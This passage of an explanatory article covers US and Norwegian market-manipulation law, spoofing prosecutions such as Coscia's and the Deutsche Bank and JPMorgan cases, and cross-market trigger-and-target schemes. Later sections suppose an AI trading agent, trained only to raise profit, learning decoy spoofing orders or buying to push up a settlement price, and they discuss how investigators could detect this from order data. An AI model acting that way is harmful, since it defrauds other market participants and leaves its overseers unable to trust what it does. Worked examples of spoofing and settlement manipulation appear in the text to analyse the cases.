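| Artificial price | Not required | Required, except for an attempt |
| Deception | Required | Not required |

Rule 180.2 keeps the four elements. Rule 180.1 drops the artificial price requirement and lowers the standard of intent to recklessness, but only for conduct involving deception. Under the CFTC's definition, people act recklessly when they fall so far short of ordinary care that they could hardly have failed to realise what they were doing. JPMorgan's 2013 settlement over its credit index trades was an early use of Rule 180.1.

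Several commenters asked the CFTC for a stricter rule. Senator Carl Levin wanted traders to have to prove that their conduct was not manipulative, but the CFTC left the burden of proof with the government. The Petroleum Marketers Association wanted the recklessness standard to impose extra duties of care on firms with automated trading systems. The CFTC declined to add such duties to the rule, though it would consider a failure to supervise when deciding whether a firm had broken it.

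How much the newer power adds depends on what counts as deception. Under Rule 180.1, a trader who keeps its plans quiet deceives no one unless it already has a duty to disclose them. But an order can itself give a false impression, as the CFTC argued in its case against the food company Kraft. AgWeb's *Kraft Accused of Market Manipulation in Wheat* reports that Kraft bought $90 million of wheat futures in December 2011, equal to six months' supply. The agency alleged that Kraft never meant to take delivery, that it expected sellers to see a huge buyer in the futures market and lower the price of physical wheat, and that it gained over $5.4 million when prices moved that way.

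Kraft argued that it had sent the market no message. As SEC Actions' *The CFTC, SEC and Market Manipulation* recounts, the court let the case proceed because the CFTC had alleged a false appearance of demand. The same court read Rule 180.1 as covering only fraudulent manipulation, according to Goelman, in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*. The rule is therefore of less use against a trader who really wants to buy, and who buys in a way that moves the price. (Spoofing has its own ban in the Act, which requires no artificial price.)

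The securities law that the SEC enforces focuses on deception and purpose. Its general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, was the model for the CFTC's Rule 180.1. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids a series of trades that moves a share's price, or creates the appearance of active trading, if the purpose is to induce other people to buy or sell. Neither provision requires an artificial price. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether purpose alone can make real trades, made openly on an exchange, manipulative. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the court in Washington accepted that it could. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, decided the same year, the court in Philadelphia also required something that deceived the market.

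### DRW and the contract its inventors mispriced

The CFTC's best-known defeat involved a trader who openly wanted a higher settlement price. DRW, a Chicago trading firm founded by Don Wilson, began trading a new interest rate swap future in 2010. The buyer of this contract effectively paid a fixed interest rate and received a floating one, and so gained when rates rose.

DRW noticed a flaw in how the exchange valued the contract. The buyer and seller settled gains and losses in cash each day. In an ordinary cleared swap, whoever receives that cash pays interest on it, but here the recipient could keep the interest. Suppose a rise in rates to 4% earns the buyer $1 million, and an equally likely fall to 2% costs it $1 million. The buyer can invest its gain at 4%, earning $40,000 a year, or borrow to cover its loss at 2%, paying $20,000 a year. On average, the buyer gains $10,000 a year from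 interest and the seller loses the same amount. The contract was therefore worth more to a buyer than an ordinary swap at the same rate, but the exchange settled it at ordinary swap rates.

DRW bought a large position in the contract. Hardly anyone else traded it, and on days without trades the exchange could set the settlement price from bids that traders entered in a 15-minute window. Between January and August 2011, DRW entered bids in that window on at least 118 days. The bids were above ordinary swap rates, nobody accepted them, and the settlement price rose. The CFTC put DRW's profit at at least $20 million.

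The CFTC argued that DRW held a position that gained from a higher settlement price, that it bid in the settlement window to raise that price, and that the price rose above the level of comparable swaps. Wilson did not deny wanting to move the price, which was damaging under some statements of the law. The version of the test quoted in *DiPlacido* requires only that the accused intended to influence prices, and the CFTC's 2011 rulemaking describes attempted manipulation as needing "an intent to affect the market price".

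Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case without a jury, held that the CFTC had to prove an intent to cause an *artificial* price. Everyone who bids affects the price, and most bidders know it. DRW believed that the contract was worth more than it was bidding, so it thought each bid moved the price closer to the right level. The bids were also real, since any seller could have accepted one and DRW would have been pleased to buy more.

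The CFTC also failed to show that the settlement prices were artificial. Its expert compared them with the rates on ordinary swaps, which lacked the feature that made this contract more valuable. According to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2018), the judge called the expert's conclusions "absurd", "near religious" and "circular". The reasoning was circular because the agency inferred that the prices were artificial from DRW's intent to influence them, and that the intent was manipulative from the artificial prices. Sullivan also wrote that it is not illegal to be smarter than one's counterparties.

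The decision seems right on its facts, but it depends heavily on them. Outsiders could check DRW's explanation of the contract's value, and it held up. A trader with a large position and a less convincing model could offer the same defense. The court also applied the older law, since the bidding ended in the month that Rule 180.1 took effect. The newer rule might not have changed the result, because it is hard to call a bid deceptive when the bidder hopes someone will accept it.

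### The Norwegian traders and the predictable algorithm

In 2007 and 2008, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two day traders in Norway, noticed that a program quoting prices for thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange adjusted its quotes by about the same amount after a trade, whatever the trade's size. The program belonged to Timber Hill, part of the US broker Interactive Brokers. Larsen and Veiby had no theory about what the shares were worth.

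Suppose the program offers to buy at 10.00 kroner and sell at 10.10, and raises both quotes by 0.05 after each purchase. A trader buys 5,000 shares at 10.10, then makes ten purchases of ten shares each. The program now offers to buy at 10.55. The trader sells everything back to it and makes about 2,250 kroner, after spending only about 1,000 on the small purchases that moved the price.

The small purchases served no purpose except to change the price. An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in May 2012. It reasoned, broadly, that the trades were genuine and open, that Timber Hill's own program had determined the response to them, and that the two men had not given other investors a false picture of the market.

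This acquittal is harder to justify than the outcome in DRW, because DRW could at least argue that it had corrected a price. The Norwegians pushed quotes up and then traded in the other direction, with no view that the shares were worth 10.55. A US court following *DiPlacido* might well have found both the intent and the artificial price. The main point in the traders' favour is that the loss fell on Timber Hill, a professional firm that had written a bad rule and could rewrite it. That point is less persuasive if an ordinary investor relied on the quotes in the meantime.

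### Fischel and Ross: should real trades ever be illegal?

The two acquittals fit an argument that Daniel Fischel and David Ross made in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They would have kept the law against fraud, including false rumours and fictitious trades in which someone secretly buys from themselves. But they argued that the law should not forbid manipulation by real trades. The argument runs roughly as follows:

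1. A ban needs a definition that separates manipulative trades from others by something that outsiders can observe.
2. The usual definitions fail. "Interfering with supply and demand" is no help, since every order is part of supply or demand. "Inducing others to trade" describes any attractive bid. "Causing an artificial price" requires knowing the correct price, which nobody does.
3. The only definition left is a state of mind. The trader means to move the price, doesn't believe that it would have moved that way otherwise, and expects to profit only from having moved it.
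4. Most trades made in that state of mind lose money. Someone who pushes a price up by buying will push it down again by selling, and pays fees both times.
5. Courts often misread states of mind, so a ban will deter some honest traders, which makes markets less liquid and prices less accurate.
6. A ban therefore costs more than it saves, because it punishes mistakes about intent to prevent schemes that would mostly fail anyway.

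The fourth premise follows from the earlier simple model of price impact if selling the shares back moves the price down the same path. The trader then buys and sells at the same average price and makes no profit before fees.

But the premise fails for a trader who also holds enough cash-settled futures and can wait to sell the shares until the exchange has set the settlement price. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi's *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (1992) shows that a trader with no information about value can profit from this strategy even when everyone else in the market is rational. Steve Thel's *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1994) similarly describes manipulators who profit through contracts tied to a price they can briefly control.

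The symmetry also fails in the Norwegian case, because small purchases moved the quotes as much as large ones. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, 1992) describes a third way to profit from manipulation. If other investors can't tell whether a large buyer knows something, they may pay more for the shares, and the buyer can sell to them at a profit. So the claim that manipulation is mostly self-deterring holds for a trader who buys and sells one company's shares in a market with steady price impact, but it applies to few of the cases that regulators bring.

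The second premise is stronger, but it isn't decisive either. *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (2008), by Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan, proposes a definition based on harm. Under this definition, a strategy is manipulative only if it makes prices less accurate as a guide to where resources should go and also makes the market less liquid for people who want to transfer risk. The definition requires both harms because ordinary informed trading can reduce liquidity too. Dealers who fear that a buyer knows more than they do will charge everyone a little more, but the buyer's information makes the price more accurate.

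This definition sorts the cases fairly well. DiPlacido's trades moved the settlement price away from prices at which others were willing to trade, and made the closing minutes riskier for anyone with an honest order. DRW's bids probably made the settlement price more accurate. The Norwegians made Timber Hill's quotes less accurate for a while, and a firm that loses money this way will tend to quote worse prices or stop quoting, so the acquittal looks doubtful under this definition.

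But harm is difficult to measure, and in DRW the CFTC's expert measured it with the wrong model of the contract. Kyle and Viswanathan also require intent, since they would punish only someone who meant to pursue a harmful scheme. During the 2011 rulemaking, economists at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, offered the CFTC a definition closer to DiPlacido's method. They defined manipulation as unusual trading that sets a price and is intended to change it, in order to profit on other transactions that take that price. Investigators can observe both the uneconomic trade and the second position. The CFTC declined to adopt this definition because it preferred to weigh all the circumstances.

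### The circle between price and intent

Fischel and Ross's objection to the word "artificial" still applies to the CFTC's test. The second element requires that the accused meant to cause an artificial price, so the price they aimed at must have been artificial. But under *Indiana Farm Bureau*, a price is artificial when an illegitimate force produced it, and the usual way to show that an order is an illegitimate force is to show that the trader meant to distort the price. The reasoning is then circular, because the order is manipulative if it aims at an artificial price, and the price is artificial if a manipulative order produced it.

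The law firm Robins Kaplan has argued that improper motive can itself make a price illegitimate, because market prices are supposed to convey honest information about value. On that view, one of two identical bids could produce an artificial price and the other a legitimate one, depending on the bidder's motive. The CFTC has come close to the same position, writing that an artificial price may sometimes "follow inescapably" from proof of what the trader did. The exchange operator CME complained that this merged separate elements of the test, and the agency answered that some cases would still need economic analysis.

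The reasoning is no longer circular if investigators can establish either the artificial price or the intent without assuming the other. In *Cargill* they had prices from other years and markets, which did not depend on Cargill's intent. In *DiPlacido* they had tapes, which would have revealed the plan even if it had failed. If the price fell back to $50.00 the morning after the fund bought 200,000 shares before the close, with no news to explain the fall, that would be some evidence that the purchase had distorted the price. It would be weak evidence of intent, because a clumsy but honest purchase can have the same effect. EU law can treat such an effect as manipulation without proof of intent.

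Intent is harder to establish when software does the trading. In April 2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray raised the problem of proving intent when an AI system develops a manipulative pattern by itself. The defence in DRW relied on DRW's belief about what the contract was worth, which DRW could explain and a judge could test against its bids. An agent trained only to increase profit may have no estimate of value to compare with its bids.

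## Spoofing: what prosecutors used to prove that orders were never meant to trade

DRW won its case partly because it would have welcomed someone accepting its bids. Spoofers hope that nobody accepts their bids or offers, which they place only to change what other traders believe. The US ban on spoofing depends on the trader's intent, so prosecutors have to show what a trader meant to do with an order when placing it.

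Suppose a trader wants to buy five wheat contracts at $6.00 a bushel when the lowest offer is $6.01. The trader bids for five at $6.00, then offers 200 at $6.02.

| Price | Order book before | Order book after |
|---|---|---|
| $6.02 | 40 for sale | 240 for sale |
| $6.01 | 40 for sale | 40 for sale |
| $6.00 | 40 wanted | 45 wanted |
| $5.99 | 40 wanted | 40 wanted |

Other traders now see 280 contracts for sale and bids for only 85, so they expect the price of wheat to fall. Some sellers stop waiting for $6.01 and accept $6.00, and the trader gets the five contracts and cancels the offer of 200. The trader then does the same in reverse, offering five at $6.01 and bidding for 200 at $5.99. The profit is one cent a bushel on 25,000 bushels, or $250. If someone accepted the large offer, the trader would have sold a million bushels without wanting to, and would lose $10,000 for every cent the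 price rose.

### The 2010 ban and the ordinary cancelled order

The Dodd-Frank Act banned spoofing on futures exchanges from July 2011. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors do not have to prove that the price moved.

Cancelling an order is normal. A firm that quotes prices to both buyers and sellers replaces its quotes whenever the market moves, and defence lawyers in the first spoofing trial pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The CFTC tried to distinguish spoofing from ordinary cancellation in its 2013 guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority*. Under the guidance, recklessness is not enough for a violation. A trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to complete a trade does not break the law, but a partial fill is not an automatic defence, and a single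 order can be a violation. The agency gave four examples of spoofing: orders meant to overload an exchange's quotation system, to delay other people's trades, to give a false appearance of depth, or to push the price artificially up or down.

The Futures Industry Association had objected that the definition would catch hedgers. A firm that needs 100 contracts might bid for 150 to be sure of getting them, then cancel the last 50. The CFTC answered that it would look at the market context and the trader's pattern of fills. One difference from the wheat example is that this hedger's large order is on the same side of the market as the trade it wants, so each fill brings it closer to its hedge until it has 100 contracts. In the wheat example, every fill of the large offer would take the trader further from the position it wanted.

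The same part of the Act bans intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading while an exchange is setting a settlement price. That ban could apply to the merchant's agent that sold 2,000 contracts in the last two minutes of Friday's trading, even if no one can prove that anyone meant to cancel an order or distort the price.

### Coscia's decoys

In July 2013 the CFTC imposed its first penalty under the spoofing ban, ordering Michael Coscia and his firm, Panther Energy Trading, to pay $2.8 million, according to Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*. A criminal trial followed in October 2015. The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. In August 2017 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the convictions in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, an opinion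 by Judge Ripple.

For about ten weeks from August 2011, Coscia traded with two custom-written programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Small orders could be for as few as five contracts, and large ones were for 50 or more. In one round, the software offered to sell five copper contracts above the market price, at 32755 in the exchange's notation. It placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and a buyer took the five contracts. The software then bid to buy five at 32750, offered to sell 184 at 32770 and 32765, bought the five and cancelled the large orders.

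The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one tick, the smallest price step, on five contracts. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

Prosecutors compared these orders with one another and with those of other traders:

- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders filled, against 0.08% of the large ones. On a second exchange, ICE, about 52% of 6,782 small orders filled, against 0.5% of 24,814 large ones.
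- Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.
- Coscia's average order was 1,592% of the size of the average trade. For other market participants the figure ranged from 91% to 264%.
- Coscia accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent crude futures on ICE over two months.

John Redman, a compliance director at ICE, testified that most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader Redman's team had found with one cancellation rate for small orders and a completely different one for large orders. That difference is more informative than the overall cancellation rate, because a trader who cancels often for ordinary reasons, such as a moving market, should cancel small orders often too.

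The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs. He testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other firms' algorithms. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. It also cancelled them if they began to fill, or once the small order had filled completely.

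Coscia argued that the orders were real because anyone quick enough could trade with them. He also compared them with lawful orders that cancel automatically or hide information. Judge Ripple accepted that some people did trade with them, but held that this didn't make the scheme honest, because Coscia had used the orders to create a false impression of where the market was going.

| Type of order | How it works | Does the trader want it to fill? |
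|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss | Sells once the price reaches a set level | Yes, at that level |
| Fill-or-kill | Trades in full immediately or cancels | Yes, if it can happen now |
| Iceberg | Shows part of the order and hides the rest | Yes, including the hidden part |
| Coscia's large orders | Cancelled after a short time, after a partial fill, or after the small order filled | No |

The court distinguished orders that a trader cancels because of a later event from orders that the trader never meant to fill. Cancelling because of a later event is a weak test, since Coscia's software also waited for later events before cancelling. It is more reliable to ask whether the trader ever meant to fill the order, because a fill-or-kill order has a condition under which the trader wants to trade, and Coscia's rules had none for the large orders.

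Coscia offered an explanation that resembled market making, which means quoting prices to both buyers and sellers. Coscia said that years of watching the screen had shown that people traded more when one side of the market was larger than the other, so the program made lopsided markets with a narrow gap between bid and offer. But a market maker earns money when people accept its quotes, and Coscia's program pulled its large orders when they were about to fill. It did nothing similar for the small ones. Asked why, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial, Coscia added that this carried less risk.

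At sentencing, Coscia also argued that the other traders' losses might not be real, because some of those traders could have held offsetting hedges. The court rejected this too; a victim's hedge doesn't undo the harm of trading at a distorted price.

### Sarao, the bank traders and an acquittal

The British trader Navinder Sarao faced a similar accusation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) describes the charge that Sarao used an algorithm designed to spoof stock index futures and helped cause the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, so no jury had to decide what the algorithm revealed about its owner's purpose. (Prosecutors later charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had written software for Sarao.)

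James Vorley and Cedric Chanu traded precious metals futures at Deutsche Bank and entered their orders by hand. Typically, one placed an iceberg order on one side of the market, then stacked visible orders for ten contracts each on the other. Much of this happened before the spoofing ban took effect, so prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, which required showing that the visible orders misled people. *Appendix* (2022), filed with the traders' Supreme Court petition, reprints the rulings by judges Flaum and Tharp. The Seventh Circuit held that placing an order signals an intention to trade, even though the trader doesn't promise to keep the order open.

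The jury convicted Vorley on three counts and Chanu on seven, and the judge sentenced each to a year and a day in prison. The Supreme Court later declined to hear their appeals, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Rejects Appeals by Ex-Deutsche Bank Traders Convicted of 'Spoofing'*. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of two more metals traders, Edward Bases and John Pacilio, according to Justia's *United States v. Bases* (2023).

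In the largest case, a jury in August 2022 convicted Michael Nowak, who had run JPMorgan's precious metals desk, and Gregg Smith, its top gold trader, of spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation. It acquitted both of racketeering, a charge prosecutors rarely use against traders, according to *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* (Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Another jury convicted their former colleague Christopher Jordan of wire fraud. The Seventh Circuit upheld all three traders' convictions in August 2025 (*United States v. Michael Nowak*, opinion by Judge Kirsch). The CFTC's lawsuit against Smith and Nowak ended that December with a $200,000 penalty for Smith (FX News Group, *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*).

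Prosecutors lost against Andre Flotron, a precious metals trader at UBS. The Justice Department's *United States v. Andre Flotron* lists a conspiracy charge and six counts of fraud. Only the conspiracy charge went to trial in Connecticut, because the court had dismissed the other counts as brought in the wrong district (A&O Shearman, *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges*, 2018). The jury acquitted him in four hours after a six-day trial, according to *GT Secures Spoofing Acquittal in Flotron*, published by his defence firm, Greenberg Traurig.

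Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Ex-Trader's Acquittal Shines Spotlight On Evidence Of Intent* (2018) thought the verdict showed the risk of bringing a case without more direct evidence of intent. They may be right, but the charge probably mattered too. To convict Flotron of conspiracy, the jury had to find that he had agreed with someone else to spoof. The juries that convicted Vorley, Chanu, Smith and Nowak on other counts acquitted all four of conspiracy. Flotron's jury had no other counts to consider, so his acquittal is weak evidence of how persuasive jurors find order data.

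### What the order records proved

In all three contested cases that relied on fill rates, the traders' large orders filled far less often than the orders on the other side.

| Trader | Orders the trader wanted to fill | Large or stacked orders opposite | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | 35.61% | 0.08% | Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 2011 |
| Vorley | 60% | 1.8% | August 2009 to July 2013 |
| Chanu | 57.9% | 0.4% | August 2009 to July 2013 |
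| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% | 100 selected episodes |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% | 100 selected episodes |

(Coscia's percentages count orders. The others count contracts.)

These numbers depend on which trades are counted. Prosecutors built the Deutsche Bank case around 61 trading episodes, in which the icebergs filled at nearly 90% and the visible orders at about 0.2%, a ratio of roughly 450 to one. In the wider data, the ratio was 33 to one for Vorley and 145 to one for Chanu. The defence accused prosecutors of cherry-picking, and the chosen episodes were more extreme than the wider data, though the gap there was still large. Anyone assessing a trading agent should start from its complete record.

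Part of the gap could also be innocent, because orders farther from the current price fill less often, whatever their purpose. David Liew, a Deutsche Bank trader who pleaded guilty and testified against Vorley and Chanu, explained that spoofers choose a distance close enough to influence other traders but far enough away that the order is unlikely to fill. A fairer comparison would match the spoofing orders with genuine ones placed equally far from the current price.

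Liew said a spoofer might risk $50,000 to make $5,000. If p is the chance of an unwanted fill, the scheme pays on average when

p × $50,000 < $5,000,

or when p is below 10%. If the 0.2% fill ratio is a rough guide to p, the expected cost is only $100. Quick cancellation makes the scheme profitable, and it also produces the low fill rate that gives the scheme away.

Kumar Venkataraman, a finance professor and the government's expert in the Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan trials, used this logic to argue for intent. He testified that someone who wants to trade has no good reason to keep placing orders and cancelling them immediately. The pattern makes sense only when considered with the opposite order. In the 61 Deutsche Bank episodes, the icebergs were open for three and a half hours, but about a third of their value filled during the ten minutes when the visible orders were also open.

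On February 12, 2010, for example, Vorley was trying to buy the last four of fifteen gold contracts when the price rose above the bid. He then offered to sell 110 contracts in eleven orders, which made up 58.8% of the visible order book. The midpoint between the best bid and offer fell from about $1,088.45 to $1,088.30, and the four contracts filled almost at once.

Repetition made accidents an implausible explanation. When Deutsche Bank questioned Vorley about some trades from March 2011, he blamed confusion about instructions and possibly a "fat finger", meaning a typing error. Judge Tharp held that the jury could reject this explanation, and that even a real mistake that day would not explain the rest. Over four years, Vorley had placed 1,616 groups of ten-contract orders opposite icebergs, and Chanu had placed 1,191.

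The traders also offered legitimate reasons to cancel, such as a customer changing an instruction or news changing a trader's mind. A witness from the exchange agreed that traders could cancel even because they wanted a sandwich. Tharp accepted this, but noted the same witness's testimony that the exchange did not allow cancelling to deceive. Such reasons also don't explain why the cancellations came so soon after the opposite order filled.

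A trader has a better excuse for cancelling an order if it was a hedge that is no longer needed, because the need for a hedge can disappear suddenly. If a merchant offers 200 contracts to hedge wheat in storage and then sells the wheat, it should cancel the offer, and its sales records would support the explanation. Exposure also mattered in the Deutsche Bank case. Normally one person on the desk traded in the market at a time, and a colleague who wanted the opposite trade was supposed to net it off with that person first. When Vorley or Chanu bid in the market while Liew was selling, without speaking to him, Liew inferred that they did not really want to buy.

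### What people said about the orders

Prosecutors used chat messages to show the purpose of these patterns. After Bases spoofed to help with one of Chanu's trades, Chanu remarked that Bases had tricked all the algorithms and asked him for a lesson. The next day a colleague asked whether Chanu was flashing bids to help with a sale, and Chanu said yes, "just to trigger" the algorithm. In 2007 Vorley had complained to a trader at another bank about UBS's "spoofing" and said it was illegal.

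The defence said this last message referred to the practice, from when banks phoned one another for prices, of a seller pretending to be a buyer to get a better quote. The judge let the jury decide what Vorley had meant. That was probably fair, but the message is weaker evidence than Chanu's, which described a specific trade as it happened.

Prosecutors got the rest of their evidence from former colleagues. Liew testified that he learned spoofing from Vorley and Chanu. In the JPMorgan case, three cooperating witnesses, John Edmonds, Christian Trunz and Corey Flaum, admitted their own spoofing and identified the same pattern in the defendants' trades. Trunz once saw Smith throw a pair of glasses at the screen when someone accepted a spoof order, a direct sign that Smith had not wanted it to fill.

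Such witnesses have reasons to please prosecutors, and the defence attacked Liew's credibility in particular. The courts left the jury to judge it, and noted that order data supported the testimony. Jordan was in a weaker position because Jordan had told an FBI agent in 2018 about placing large orders intending to cancel them. Jordan also said that this hadn't seemed wrong at the time. The trial judge kept that second statement from the jury, and Kirsch agreed, since not knowing that spoofing is illegal is no defence to wire fraud.

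Smith and Nowak argued that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the evidence showed at most a plan to cancel if their genuine order on the opposite side filled. The trial judge had told the jury that the intent must be unconditional, and the jury still convicted. Kirsch added that a spoofer would naturally wait for the genuine order to fill, because the spoof is meant to help it fill.

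Everything a trading program does depends on some condition. If making a cancellation conditional were enough to defeat a spoofing charge, Coscia's three cancellation rules would have been a complete defence.

### The evidence that remains when nobody wrote the strategy

Suppose a fund trains an agent by reinforcement learning to increase profit, and the agent begins to trade as Coscia did, although nobody asked for decoy orders or discussed them in a chat.

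Investigators could use the same kinds of order statistics that prosecutors used against Coscia, and the firm could also keep a record of all the information available to the agent when it placed each order. Repetition would be easy to establish too, but it would be weaker evidence of intent than it is for a person. A person who does something 1,616 times is almost certainly not doing it by mistake, whereas a trained program will repeat an accidental quirk as reliably as a profitable trick. The repetition would show that the behaviour is part of the agent's policy, but investigators would still need to find out whether it raised the agent's reward.

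Program design remains fully usable as evidence if the agent's strategy is readable code. A language model might write rules that cancel a large offer whenever a small bid fills, and an investigator could read them without a witness like Park. A learned policy has no such rules to read, but the order data may still show when it cancels. Someone who has just bought five contracts normally has slightly more reason to sell, so a market maker in that position would usually leave its offers in place. An agent that regularly withdraws a large offer milliseconds after its small bid fills does the opposite. This pattern would be even harder to explain if the agent kept its offers when the price moved by the same amount for other reasons.

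An agent's response to a fill can also help show whether it meant the order to trade. If it didn't want the fill, it may immediately buy back what it sold, at a loss.

When an AI agent does the trading, prosecutors lose most of the messages and witnesses. A language-model agent does leave text, and a plan to "create selling pressure" written before the order would be powerful evidence. An innocent plan would be much weaker evidence, since it might not be what caused the trade. Engineers could testify about the reward they chose and any warning signs they saw in testing, which would help establish what the firm knew. Unlike Liew, they could not say what the orders were for.

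That gap may be serious in court. Coscia's jury heard from Park, the Deutsche Bank jury from Liew, and the JPMorgan jury from three former colleagues. Jordan's jury heard Jordan's own admissions. We therefore can't tell from these convictions whether a jury would find intent from order data alone.

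## When a trader both hedges and gains from moving the price

The fund that bought 200,000 shares before the close wanted its whole order filled, because only real purchases would raise the closing price and the payout on its futures. Such a case is harder to judge from order records than spoofing, in which a trader places a large order hoping that nobody accepts it. In the fund's case, there are no suspicious cancellations to count, and the fund may also have had an ordinary reason to buy.

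### Two legs and the price between them

Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, worked out a fuller version of the definition that Brattle Group economists had offered the CFTC. They divide a scheme into two legs and a link. The trigger is the trade that moves a price, the target is the position that pays out on that price, and the nexus is the price that connects them. For the fund, these were the share purchase, the futures and the closing price. When the legs are in different markets, as in SEBI's case against the trading firm Jane Street, this is cross-market manipulation. (Some schemes need no second position, because the trader sells to people who follow the price up.)

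In their main example, a website publishes the average price of recent flat sales, and local sellers treat it as the going rate. Nineteen flats have sold for $500,000 each. An owner sells a twentieth for $100,000, which lowers the average to $480,000, and then buys 50 flats at that price. The owner loses $400,000 on the sale but saves $1 million on the purchases, for a net gain of $600,000.

The owner doesn't need a large share of the market to move the price. Anyone who tried to sell a flat for $700,000 would lose the buyer to a cheaper seller, but other traders have no reason to compete for a trade that loses $400,000. A small trader can therefore move a price by trading at a loss, provided that other people keep relying on the price afterwards.

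The position that gains from a price move (the target) can be much larger than the trade that causes the move (the trigger), because the target's holder accepts whatever price results. In 2006 Brian Hunter, a trader at the hedge fund Amaranth, sold natural gas futures during the 30 minutes that set their settlement price. Amaranth lost money on those futures, but it held larger positions elsewhere that gained when the settlement price fell.

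### What the purchase costs and what it earns

Suppose a contract trades at $100, and each unit that an agent buys just before settlement temporarily raises the price by $0.001. Buying 1,000 units takes the price to $101, so the agent pays $100.50 on average and loses $500 when the price returns to $100 after the exchange has set the settlement price. If the agent also has 5,000 units of long cash-settled exposure, the $1 rise earns it $5,000 on that exposure, for a net gain of $4,500.

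This is the same simple model of price impact as in the opening example. If the agent buys q units, has Q units of exposure and adds λ to the price with each unit it buys, its profit is

λqQ − λq²/2.

The derivative with respect to q is λQ − λq, which is zero at q = Q. Each additional unit adds λQ to the value of the exposure and costs λq in overpayment, so the agent should keep buying until its purchase is as large as its exposure. With 5,000 units of exposure, the results are:

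| Units bought | Price rise | Gain on exposure | Cost of impact | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.00 | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| 2,500 | $2.50 | $12,500 | $3,125 | $9,375 |
| 5,000 | $5.00 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 7,500 | $7.50 | $37,500 | $28,125 | $9,375 |
| 10,000 | $10.00 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Any purchase of fewer than 10,000 units makes money, so an agent learning by trial and error would earn a reward from almost any purchase it tried before settlement.

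Now suppose the agent is short 1,000 units and buys 1,000 to protect itself. The same $1 rise costs it $1,000 on the short exposure, on top of the $500 it overpays, so it has good reason to keep its effect on the price small. If it bought ten lots of 100, and the price recovered after each, it would overpay by only $50 in total. The last lot might still add ten cents to the settlement price, costing it another $100.

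An overseer can first check whether the trader gains or loses when its own order moves the price. But some genuine hedgers gain. Suppose a manufacturer needs 1,000 units for its factory and has already bought 1,000 units of cash-settled futures in case the price rises. If it buys everything it needs just before settlement and pushes up the price, it overpays by $500 but gains $1,000 on the futures. That leaves it $500 better off than if it had bought without moving the price.

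Ledgerwood and Carpenter would clear this manufacturer, because they derive a rule that a position no larger than the price-moving trade must be a hedge rather than a target of manipulation. However, they assume that every unit trades at the same final price. The manufacturer would then overpay by the full dollar on all 1,000 units, cancelling out its gain on the futures. In an order book, it buys the first units before the price has risen much, so the overpayment doesn't cancel the whole gain. The rule therefore suits a single closing auction but is too lenient for trading in the minutes before settlement. It also assumes that an investigator can see all the trader's positions, which the two economists acknowledge is a strong assumption.

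### Option hedges that push the price

A trader who sells options may have to move the price just to stay hedged. The bank in the opening example had sold call options on 400,000 shares and bought 200,000 shares because the options had a delta of 0.5. If the share price rises by a dollar and the delta goes up to 0.6, the bank has to buy another 40,000 shares. If buying 200,000 shares moves the price by 40 cents, buying another 40,000 adds eight cents. That raises the delta again, so the bank has to buy a few more. Together these purchases add about nine cents, so a $1.00 rise becomes $1.09. In a thinner market, where each purchase moved the price ten times as much, the same rise would become $5.00.

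A firm that has bought call options and hedged them sells after the price rises and buys after it falls, which dampens price moves. *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* (Ni, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that market makers' hedge adjustments affect the volatility of shares and the chance of a large price move.

Sometimes this kind of trading benefits the trader's other positions. GlobalCapital's *Study Says Options Traders Probably Manipulate Stock Prices* covers research co-written by Allen Poteshman, who said that option sellers traded shares in the week before expiry to stop the options from paying out. Lawrence Harris, a former chief economist of the SEC, replied that the evidence was consistent with manipulation but did not prove it. Harris seems right to be cautious, since hedging alone can keep a share's price near an option's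 strike price.

*Information-Neutral Hedging of Derivatives Under Market Impact and Manipulation Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a hedge cancels the debt it was meant to cover. A knock-out call becomes worthless if the share price touches a barrier. Suppose the share trades at $100 and the barrier is $105. Under the standard formula, a trader who sold many of these options should buy shares as the price rises. Those purchases could push the price to $105, and the trader would then owe the options' holders nothing.

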